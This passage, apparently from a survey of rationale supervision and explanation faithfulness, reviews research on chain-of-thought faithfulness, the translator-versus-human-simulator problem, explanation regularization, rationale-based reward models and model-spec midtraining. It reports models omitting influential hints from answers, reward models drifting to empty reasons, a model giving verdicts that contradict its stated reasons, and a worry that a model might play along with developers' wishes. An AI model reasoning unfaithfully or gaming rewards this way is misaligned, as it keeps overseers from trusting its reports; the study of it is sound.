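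Their diagnosis comes from social psychology. People explain behaviour by purpose as well as by cause, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), this habit, called social attribution, concerns how people explain behaviour, whatever its real causes. Readers apply the same habit to highlights, and may assume that the system summarised the text and then decided, or decided and then looked for supporting evidence. The two-part design guarantees neither, because the selector may have made its own decision and chosen words for their effect on the predictor.

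Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first answers from the full text, the selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that those words alone produce the same answer. A reader can rightly treat such a highlight as supporting evidence, but it may still omit something important. If "disappointed" alone produced a negative answer, it would pass the check and the highlight would not include "Iran".

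They also object to making plausibility the goal. People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the decision, especially if it is wrong, but aiming for plausibility favors explanations that persuade them the decision is right.

### How faithful are chains of thought?

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is one, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

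In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and cites 39% from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement than Chen and colleagues, and the model may have changed between the two studies. On Young's data, a second method of judging the chains of thought gave 94.8%. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judging method were used.

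Comparisons within one test are more informative. Young gave the same questions and hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and used one judge for all of them. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. A person checking chains of thought would therefore notice some influences much more often than others.

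In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers may omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

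Chance may also account for some of the switches. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice, so a single run is weak evidence. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, but his settings reduced randomness.

Planted hints are also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any, using 4,834 pairs of questions that should have opposite answers. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no 198 times out of 200. When they reversed the places, it argued that "south of" makes little sense for places on different continents,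 and answered no 126 times out of 200.

Their criteria count a pair as unfaithful only if the inconsistency is large and systematic. By this standard, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The low rates are encouraging, but a model can be consistent and still give the wrong account of its reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that a change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could be faithful both times.

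### Can a reader predict the next answer?

A faithful rationale should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model saw one of the tested model's decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted its decision on a slightly different patient. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

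gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction.

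GPT-5.2 gave one such rationale in a driving dilemma, in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle is plausible and many people would accept it, but it didn't predict the second decision. The predictors in this study were models, so the gains don't show how much the explanations would help people.

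Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a similar standard for behaviour they found in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. A good explanation of the error would lead a reader to expect this drop.

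They then gave predictor models three tools that describe activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour or each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The studies used different tasks and models, so both results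 could be right.

Another approach is to intervene on individual steps of a chain of thought. Researchers usually edit the text and see whether the answer changes, but it can change because the edit disrupted the model generally. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) instead altered the activations at one step to represent a different fact, and checked whether the answer changed to the one that fact implied. By this stricter test, text editing overstates faithfulness. The more capable of the two models tested was also more faithful.

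### The translator and the simulator

All these tests rely on researchers being able to check the model's answer or what influenced it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered what could go wrong when people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem as how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its developers can't observe. A system may know more than people even if both have the same evidence. For example, a drone's software might be able to identify objects from laser-scanner readings when an operator who sees every point in those readings can't.

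Suppose the expenses assistant can detect edited images, and the office trains it to answer the question "Is this receipt genuine?" The training could produce either of two reporters: a direct translator, which reports what the assistant has detected, or a human simulator, which reports what a finance officer would conclude from looking at the receipt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes both, using terms from Christiano and colleagues.

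| Receipt | Officer's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Crude forgery | Forged | Forged | Forged |
| Skilled forgery | Genuine | Forged | Genuine |

Both reporters are right about every genuine receipt and every crude forgery, so more examples of either kind can't distinguish them, just as more claims couldn't distinguish the receipt rule from the £500 rule. Skilled forgeries could, but the officer would label them "genuine", which would reward the simulator and penalise the translator. Leaving out every receipt the officer might misjudge would make the two reporters score equally again.

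Better checking catches some forgeries but doesn't remove the problem. An officer who phoned each restaurant would expose many of the skilled forgeries. The simulator could then learn to predict what an officer would conclude after phoning, but it would still be wrong whenever the restaurant was part of the fraud.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on how a system behaves can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator.

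Written reasoning raises the same problem. A model could translate its internal processing into words, or it could write what a person would write to justify the same answer. People often choose a conclusion first and then find arguments for it. A model trained on their writing may do the same, even if it writes the reasoning before the answer. The answer might also depend on the written text but not on what the words mean, just as a highlight's position can reveal the answer. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative.

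One hopeful reply is that training tends to find simple solutions, and the translator may be simpler than the simulator. The translator only has to report what the model already knows, while the simulator also has to predict what people notice and where they go wrong. But pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about what people would say. If the model's own concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take more work than imitating us.

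Another reply is that the model's concepts may not be so different from ours. "Forged" is a useful category for anyone who deals with receipts, so a capable model may well develop it too. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can recover information about truth from activations without labelled examples. This suggests that some of the relevant knowledge is accessible. However, researchers can confirm such findings only on questions whose answers they know. A model could also use a human concept correctly while storing it in a form that is hard to translate.

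Ordinary training might also produce translators by luck. The office could look for evidence by having an auditor plant forgeries that the finance officers can't detect. If the assistant reported them as forged after learning only from the officers' labels, it would be behaving like a translator on those receipts. The auditor could not run this test on forgeries that nobody in the office knew about.

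## Training models against human rationales

Rationale supervision needs a number for how far a model's reason is from a person's. With highlighted words this is easy to calculate, because each highlight is a set of scores for the same words. Researchers call the method explanation regularization. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko were already using annotators' highlights to improve text classifiers in 2007, and Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, cite a 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues among the early examples. Training minimises a total with two parts:

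total loss = task loss + λ × distance(machine highlight, human highlight)

The task loss is high when the model gives the wrong answer, and the distance is high when the model's highlight differs from the words people marked. The weight λ sets how much the distance counts.

Suppose the expenses officer's highlight scores the receipt line 1 and the purpose and amount 0 each. An assistant that bases its decisions on the amount might have scores of 0.1 for the purpose, 0.8 for the amount and 0.1 for the receipt line. Its average distance from the officer's highlight is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.6. An assistant that bases its decisions on the receipt, with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, has a distance of about 0.13. Both get all 40 past claims right, so the distance shows a difference between them that the task loss does not.

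### Highlights and unfamiliar text

*ER-Test* compared three sources of machine highlights. The gradient method computes an attribution from small changes to each word. The attention method uses the weights the network uses to combine information from different words. The learned method trains an extractor to produce highlights. Joshi and colleagues paired each source with six ways of measuring distance, and trained models to classify short reviews of films as positive or negative. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models, averaged over three training runs.

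| Source of highlight and measure of distance | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Gradient, mean absolute distance | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Attention, mean absolute distance | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Gradient, order loss | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 74.7% |

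All five models seem to perform similarly on short film reviews, the kind they had trained on, and none of the 18 combinations was significantly better than training without highlights. On the other three kinds of review, the models differ by up to 21 percentage points. This pattern is expected from the argument about the expenses batch, since a model's reason matters most on cases unlike the training data.

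The pattern was similar when Joshi and colleagues used contrast sets, in which people edit a test item so that its correct answer changes. A model scores only if it gets the original and every edited version right. The model did so on 73.9% of film reviews without highlights and 81.5% with gradient highlights and mean absolute distance.

But the best method for one task can do poorly on another. Order loss requires only that every word people marked score higher than every word they didn't. With gradient highlights, it did badly on reviews but gave the best result on a test of logical relations between unfamiliar sentences, raising the score from 46.2 to 55.3. The averages come from only three runs, and the model without highlights varied a lot on long film reviews, so chance may explain some of its deficit.

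Joshi and colleagues suggest that the learned extractor did poorly because they trained it to match people's highlights and to do the task, but not to be faithful. Like the assistant that decides by the sum but highlights the receipt line, it could match people's highlights without changing the classifier's reason.

Where the method worked, it needed little annotation. Joshi and colleagues found gains on unfamiliar text even when only a few training items had highlights, or when a task-wide word list replaced individual highlights. An hour of marking words also improved performance on such text more than an hour of labelling extra examples.

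### Random highlights as a control

Training a model with human highlights gives it information about people's reasons, but also adds an objective that makes the training data harder to memorise. To separate these two effects, researchers can train another model on highlights that contain no useful information.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *BERT, are you paying attention?* on BERT and DeBERTa, two small language models often used to classify text. They trained some models to attend to the words people had marked, and others to attend to the same number of random words. Where possible, they chose the random words from those people had not marked, so one would expect these highlights to be useless or harmful.

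The two kinds of highlight often worked about equally well. Both improved results on sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something), especially when the model had only 100 or 200 training examples. Training the model to spread its attention evenly over all the words did roughly as well as no attention training.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that human and random highlights both add noise, which stops a model from memorising its training examples. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that there was no real pattern to learn. An ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and an ordinary DeBERTa after about 70. The models with human or random highlights did not overfit to the shuffled labels in this way.

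The researchers also used SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution to an output, to check whether the models had changed what they relied on. Models whose attention had moved towards the words people chose did not have SHAP explanations closer to those words. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that Ferreira, Titov and Aziz found a similar result in 2025 with other explanation methods. SHAP may miss subtle changes, or the models' attention may have moved without changing how they decided.

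These results make the gains in *ER-Test* harder to interpret, because it compared against a model that had no highlights. The doubt applies most directly to the attention rows in the table. Gradient highlights come closer to measuring what affects the answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues did not train on them.

Human highlights did have a clear advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that positive reviews used only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. They then tested the models on ordinary reviews without the shortcut. These are BERT's scores, where 1 is perfect, with mean squared error as the distance measure.

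| Training | 25% of reviews changed | 50% changed | 75% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Random highlights | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Human highlights | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

With 75% of the reviews changed, human highlights beat random ones on four of the five distance measures. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of highlight drew attention away from the shortcut. Human highlights therefore probably did better because the words people had marked gave the model something better to use.

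The advantage was limited. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. With 75% of the training reviews changed, BERT scored 0.01 on these reviews even with human highlights. Using mean absolute distance, DeBERTa scored 0.37 with human highlights, 0.20 with random ones and 0.05 with none. The £600 claim with a receipt presents a similar conflict, because the sum and the receipt point to different decisions. Highlights might help the assistant judge claims where the sum is uninformative but still not stop it from rejecting this one.

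More recent work on attention has focused on the quality of explanations. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on English and Portuguese posts with human highlights. They report explanations 2.4 times better than current baselines' and more faithful, without a loss of fairness between groups. The training rewards attention that matches people's highlights, so some improvement in plausibility is almost guaranteed, but it is less certain that the classifiers decide differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested attention training on four datasets, and it improved results on unfamiliar text for all but HateXplain, the English dataset that Eilertsen and colleagues also used.

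### Written reasons as training text

A written reason has no fixed set of words to score, so researchers often train the model to produce the reason itself. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did this with comparisons. They started from direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the model's starting point. Just and colleagues added a second term:

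total loss = preference loss − γ × log(probability of the written reason)

The model assigns this probability to the reason when given the prompt, both responses, and which response won. The weight γ serves the same purpose as λ. Assigning the reason a low probability increases the loss, so training pushes the model towards being able to explain the choice.

On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to level off at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o. When training also used written reasons, the model reached that rate with 3,000 comparisons and eventually passed 66%. Its answers were also less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's. Some of the reasons mentioned conciseness, while people reading only the comparisons might not notice that length mattered.

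However, a language model wrote these reasons, not a person. Just and colleagues told the model which response had won and asked it to explain why. In the main experiments, they then trained this same model. The reasons could contain only what the model could infer from the responses, the verdict and its existing expectations. If the real annotator had an unusual motive, the model would have written a more ordinary one.

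Just and colleagues also deliberately damaged some of the reasons. When they shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to the wrong pair of responses, the resulting model won under 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons instead, the resulting model won 10%. Both results show that the content of the reasons matters, but they don't show whether damaged reasons are worse than no reasons, because neither model was compared with one trained with plain DPO.

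The training method may explain the contrast with random highlights. An irrelevant highlight changes only where the model directs its attention. With written reasons, the model also learns to write the text itself, so thousands of irrelevant ones teach it to respond to a prompt with unrelated text. That could ruin its answers whether or not it had learned anything about the preferences.

General reasons, which mentioned things like clarity or directness, produced good results with fewer examples than detailed ones did. Just and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why reasons should help, which fits this finding. They compare upper limits on how much worse a model could do on new pairs than on its training pairs. Without reasons, the limit grows with the amount of detail the model stores about the responses beyond what predicts the preference. For a model trained with reasons,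 Just and colleagues replace that amount with δ + η₁, where δ is assumed to be small and η₁ is a ceiling on H(R|Z), the uncertainty that remains about the reason R once the preference Z is known.

η₁ is small only if someone could guess the reason just from knowing which response won. "It is clearer and shorter" comes close to meeting this condition, but "It keeps every advertisement under 100 characters" doesn't, because it depends on the particular responses. So the proof applies best to the least specific reasons, while the case for rationale supervision rests on specific ones, such as the missing receipt. The upper limits also don't guarantee that the model trained with reasons will make fewer errors.

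### Matching a judge's reasons one by one

Reward models are a natural place to use human reasons, because a reward model that prefers answers for bad reasons passes those reasons on to every model it trains. A generative reward model writes out its reasons before choosing the better of two responses, rather than giving only a score, so researchers can compare its reasons with those of human reviewers.

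Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a way to do this at the Qwen team of the technology company Alibaba. They describe right verdicts with wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that hides its goals from its developers, and Wang and colleagues did not look for hidden goals. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of human reasons that a model recovers:

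1. GPT-5 splits the reviewers' comments on a pair of responses into separate points. It keeps specific criticisms, merges duplicates and drops vague remarks such as "overall poor".
2. The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance, up to a fixed number such as five, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model, the matcher, scores how well the model's reasons cover each human one, from 0 for a missing, contradictory or vague point to 1 for a full match.
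4. Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a broad complaint can't collect credit for several specific ones. The pairing with the highest total is used.
5. That total, divided by the number of human reasons, is the score for the item. Rationale consistency is the average over all items.

The main test has 1,000 items from HelpSteer3, a set of expert comparisons covering code, science, general conversation and several languages. Each item has three to seven human reasons, with an average of 4.37.

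In one item, a user asks for advertisements for Tips, about playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. The reviewers preferred response B and gave four reasons. The first three are that response A never names Tips, uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit. The fourth, that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, counts against B.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, found that A broke the limit and never named the product, and that B omitted "in advance". It missed only the hashtags and scored 3 out of 4. o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. Its reasons included B's emoji, clear labels and description of its own advertisements as under 100 characters. A lenient matcher might have given o3-mini some credit for mentioning the limit, but the model had accepted B's description without checking the length. It could presumably have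 accepted a false description too.

Across 19 models, those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. Although o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash similarly matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdict accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency.

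A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how a person would score. The human list combines comments from several reviewers, and one reviewer rarely makes every point. In another of the paper's examples, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The merged list has three criticisms, but one of the three reviewers mentioned only the first and would have scored about 0.33 on a strict count.

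The same example shows how a good reason can go unrewarded. One reviewer noted that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped this from the list of human reasons as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the pair, it criticised response A for switching to Geoffrey Howe without addressing Douglas Hurd. That criticism is sensible and arguably addresses the key to the user's confusion, but the human list no longer contained a reason that matched it.

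The choice of matcher seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-R1 in place of a Qwen model and got nearly identical results. Model rankings were also similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing items with different annotators. The two matchers could still share a bias, such as favoring reasons phrased the way a language model would phrase them.

### From a measure to a reward

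To use human reasons in training, Wang and colleagues needed a score that also reflected the order of the model's list, so they chose average precision. For each reason that matched a human one, they calculated the share of matches in the list up to and including that reason. They then added these shares and divided the total by the number of human reasons.

Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model lists five, three of which match theirs. If the matches are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) ÷ 4 = 0.69. If they are in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) ÷ 4 = 0.36. With full matches, rationale consistency would be 0.75 in both cases. The model therefore gets almost twice the score for putting the matching reasons earlier in its list.

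The reward also penalizes a model for giving reasons that people missed, if matching reasons come after them. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5's first, third and fourth reasons matched, for a score of 0.81. Without its second reason, about Douglas Hurd, it would have scored 1. A model trained on this reward would learn to leave such a point out or move it to the end, where it wouldn't lower the score. The model would also have some incentive to write long lists, because extra reasons at the end might match. Wang and colleagues lifted the length limit during training but restored it for testing, so padding can't explain their test results.

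The complete reward is a product:

reward = average precision × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the verdict agrees with the reviewers and 0 otherwise. Explanation regularization adds its two parts, so a good highlight can partly make up for a wrong answer. Here, a model gets nothing if its verdict is wrong, even with excellent reasons, or if none of its reasons match.

Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on this reward and another on the outcome alone. The table shows how each copy's rationale consistency changed.

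| Training | HelpSteer3 items | Creative-writing items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Outcome and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. After training, 62.0% of them praised the winner without comparing it to the loser, up from 17.8% before. In the copy trained with human reasons in the reward, the figure fell to 0.05%. Both copies earned nearly the same outcome reward throughout training, so the outcome-only model lost little reward by abandoning its checks.

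Part of that fall may come from the format of the human lists. For HelpSteer3, GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors, so praise has little to match in those lists. The creative-writing lists also include strengths, and on them the trained model improved on the untrained model by only 1.4 percentage points. The model may have learned the format of the HelpSteer3 lists as well as how the reviewers judge.

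The judge's verdicts also improved on other tests, which is stronger evidence. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors and ignore style, the larger of two models scored 87.1% when trained with the combined reward and 84.9% when trained on the outcome alone. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% without it. The smaller model gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench. Much of the larger model's improvement was in code, where a judge has to find the fault, while its scores in mathematics and safety were flat or slightly lower.

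Wang and colleagues then used each of the two reward models to train a third model to answer users. It scored 69.1% on creative-writing prompts with the combined reward model and 62.0% with the outcome-only one. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

These comparisons changed only the reward, so it is reasonable to credit the reward for the gains. It is less clear whether the reasons had to come from humans, since rewarding any specific, checkable criticism might have discouraged empty praise just as well. A control equivalent to the random highlights could test this by rewarding the model for matching specific criticisms that are true of the responses but that no reviewer thought important.

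### When a model supplies the right reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on this question, because most of its reference reasons came from a model. The paper defines spurious correctness as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point. In its example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but gives the sympathetic reply's bullet points as the reason.

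Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three standard tests. When Lai and colleagues used each to train an assistant, the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, although its reward continued to rise. The reward models' rates of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 items, 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, helped to explain the difference.

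Lai and colleagues then trained reward models that earned a reward of 1 if both the verdict and the reasons were right, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, and the average score across eight benchmarks for an assistant trained with each version. The assistant averaged 53.9 before this training.

| Training of the reward model | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Assistant's average score |
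|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Outcome only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Outcome and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone improved the verdicts but made the reasons worse, as in the work by Wang and colleagues. But for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the same kind of training slightly reduced spurious correctness on the same items, from 45.8% to 44.6%. With the smaller reward model, adding reasons raised the assistant's average score from 57.6 to 59.7 but lowered its score on a test of following precise instructions from 30.3 to 26.9.

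Lai and colleagues also found that how often a reward model reached the right verdict for the right reasons predicted the assistant's performance far better than its accuracy did. The correlations were between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. The calculation covered only a handful of reward models, including RRM-32B, so a single collapse may have contributed a lot to the high correlations.

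The reference reasons deserve some suspicion because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them. For HelpSteer3, it summarised human reviewers' comments, but for most of the other data it received only the preferred answer and instructions to justify it. If it found no important difference between the responses, it was told to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justified the preference. A reference reason could therefore cite empathy when the person had chosen a sympathetic reply for its bullet points.

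Gemini 3 Pro also decided which reasons counted as right in the tests. It agreed well with human annotators, but the sample was only 53 cases. Its own spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, the lowest of any model, which is unsurprising because it was marked against its own summaries. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had 11.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much worse-looking 0.4 that Wang and colleagues report for the best models, because the two studies measure different things. A judge that finds the decisive point can pass Lai and colleagues' test even if it misses most of the other criticisms on the human list.

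Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several good reasons can support the same verdict and that a strict comparison might penalise some of them, but they reply that strong models rarely fail the test, which suggests the right reason is usually fairly objective. But strong models may agree with one another more than with people. In the moral judgements that Machidon and colleagues collected, frontier models' reasons overlapped with each other far more than with human reasons. Agreement with Gemini 3 Pro is therefore weak evidence of agreement with human intent, even where it makes a better reward model.

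### Does the judge use the reasons it gives?

Both teams scored the reasons a judge wrote, but these may not be the actual reasons for its verdict. The judge writes them before its verdict, but it could still choose a winner based on the emoji first and then write the kind of criticisms that reviewers like.

In one failed experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for its reasons and ignored the outcome, and it learned to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. It could list the reviewers' criticisms of response A and then choose A. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the outcome removes the reward for such contradictions, but a model can meet that condition by making its reasons and verdict agree, even if it settled on the verdict first.

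The higher scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench suggest that the model learned more than how to attach better-sounding reasons to its verdicts, since that alone would give it no obvious advantage at finding faults in unfamiliar code. Writing specific criticisms may make the model do the checking that leads to a better verdict. The richer reward may also have improved its judgement in ways its written reasons don't describe.

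Editing the responses would help to distinguish these explanations. In the advertisement item, a researcher could add the name Tips to response A, shorten it to under 100 characters and remove the hashtags, while keeping B's emoji and labels. A judge that relies on the reviewers' reasons should then prefer A, which would still include the idea of playing in advance, while one that relies on presentation would probably still choose B.

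## Teaching the principles behind desired behaviour

Rationale supervision needs a reference reason for every training case and a score for how well the model's reason matches it. A developer can avoid both by writing down the intended reasons once and teaching them to the model as general knowledge. The expenses office could write a memo: "We ask for receipts because a receipt shows that the expense took place. Large sums are fine if the claimant can prove them." Four rules fit the 40 past claims equally well, but only the receipt rule also fits the memo.

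The memo could also help with claims that nobody has labelled. An assistant that knows what receipts are for might work out that a card statement serves much the same purpose. But this approach doesn't check whether the assistant uses the memo's reason. The assistant could learn to recite the memo and keep deciding claims by their amount, so the evidence has to come from how it handles new cases.

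AI developers write much longer documents of this kind, called model specs, which describe how their models should behave and, in some cases, why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its model spec a constitution.

### Two ways to train on a spec

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, teaches a model a spec through worked answers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a version of its first stage. They gave a model questions along with the rules that applied to them, and told it to consider the rules while reasoning. They kept the responses whose reasoning and answers were both consistent with the rules, then trained the model on them without the rules in the prompt. The office could do the same by letting the assistant consult the memo while it worked through old claims, then training it to reproduce its best work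 without the memo.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage before the model sees any worked answers:

1. The developer pretrains a model in the usual way.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec, including the reasons behind it. They resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, emails and research papers, rather than conversations with an assistant.
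3. The pretrained model learns to predict the next word of these documents. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the later stages.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on demonstration data, which shows an assistant behaving as the spec requires.

The documents are supposed to teach the model what the spec requires and why, and the demonstrations to teach it to act accordingly.

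It may matter whether midtraining comes before or after a model learns that it is an assistant. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader worried that a model with a concept of itself might infer that its developers wanted it to display certain traits, and play along. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes first. However, their main safety tests used models that had already learned they were assistants. The researcher also accepted that a capable model might later work out that the midtraining documents were synthetic.

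### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer things that are affordable and easy to get, but only has demonstrations about cheese. In them, the assistant says things like "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". An assistant could say this because it prefers affordable things, because it prefers American things, or without holding any wider value at all.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs for the same cheese preferences. One attributed them to affordability and the other to a preference for American culture. They trained one copy of a small pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

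Each copy generalised to the value in its own spec. The affordability copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects. Copies that had read the documents but had general chat training instead of the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. The results are averages over four training runs.

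The documents seem to solve underspecification by supplying the reason that the examples leave open. But a model trained on many documents about affordability might favour cheap paintings regardless of what it had learned about cheese. If the documents change what the model learns from the cheese conversations, training on both should have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of training on each alone.

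Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated this extra effect:

extra effect = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is the model's score for the value. Suppose a model favours the cheaper item 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 42% with the cheese conversations, 50% with the documents and 65% with both. The extra effect is 65 − 42 − 50 + 40 = 13 percentage points. The table gives the measured effects as fractions, so 0.13 would mean 13 points. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

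| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

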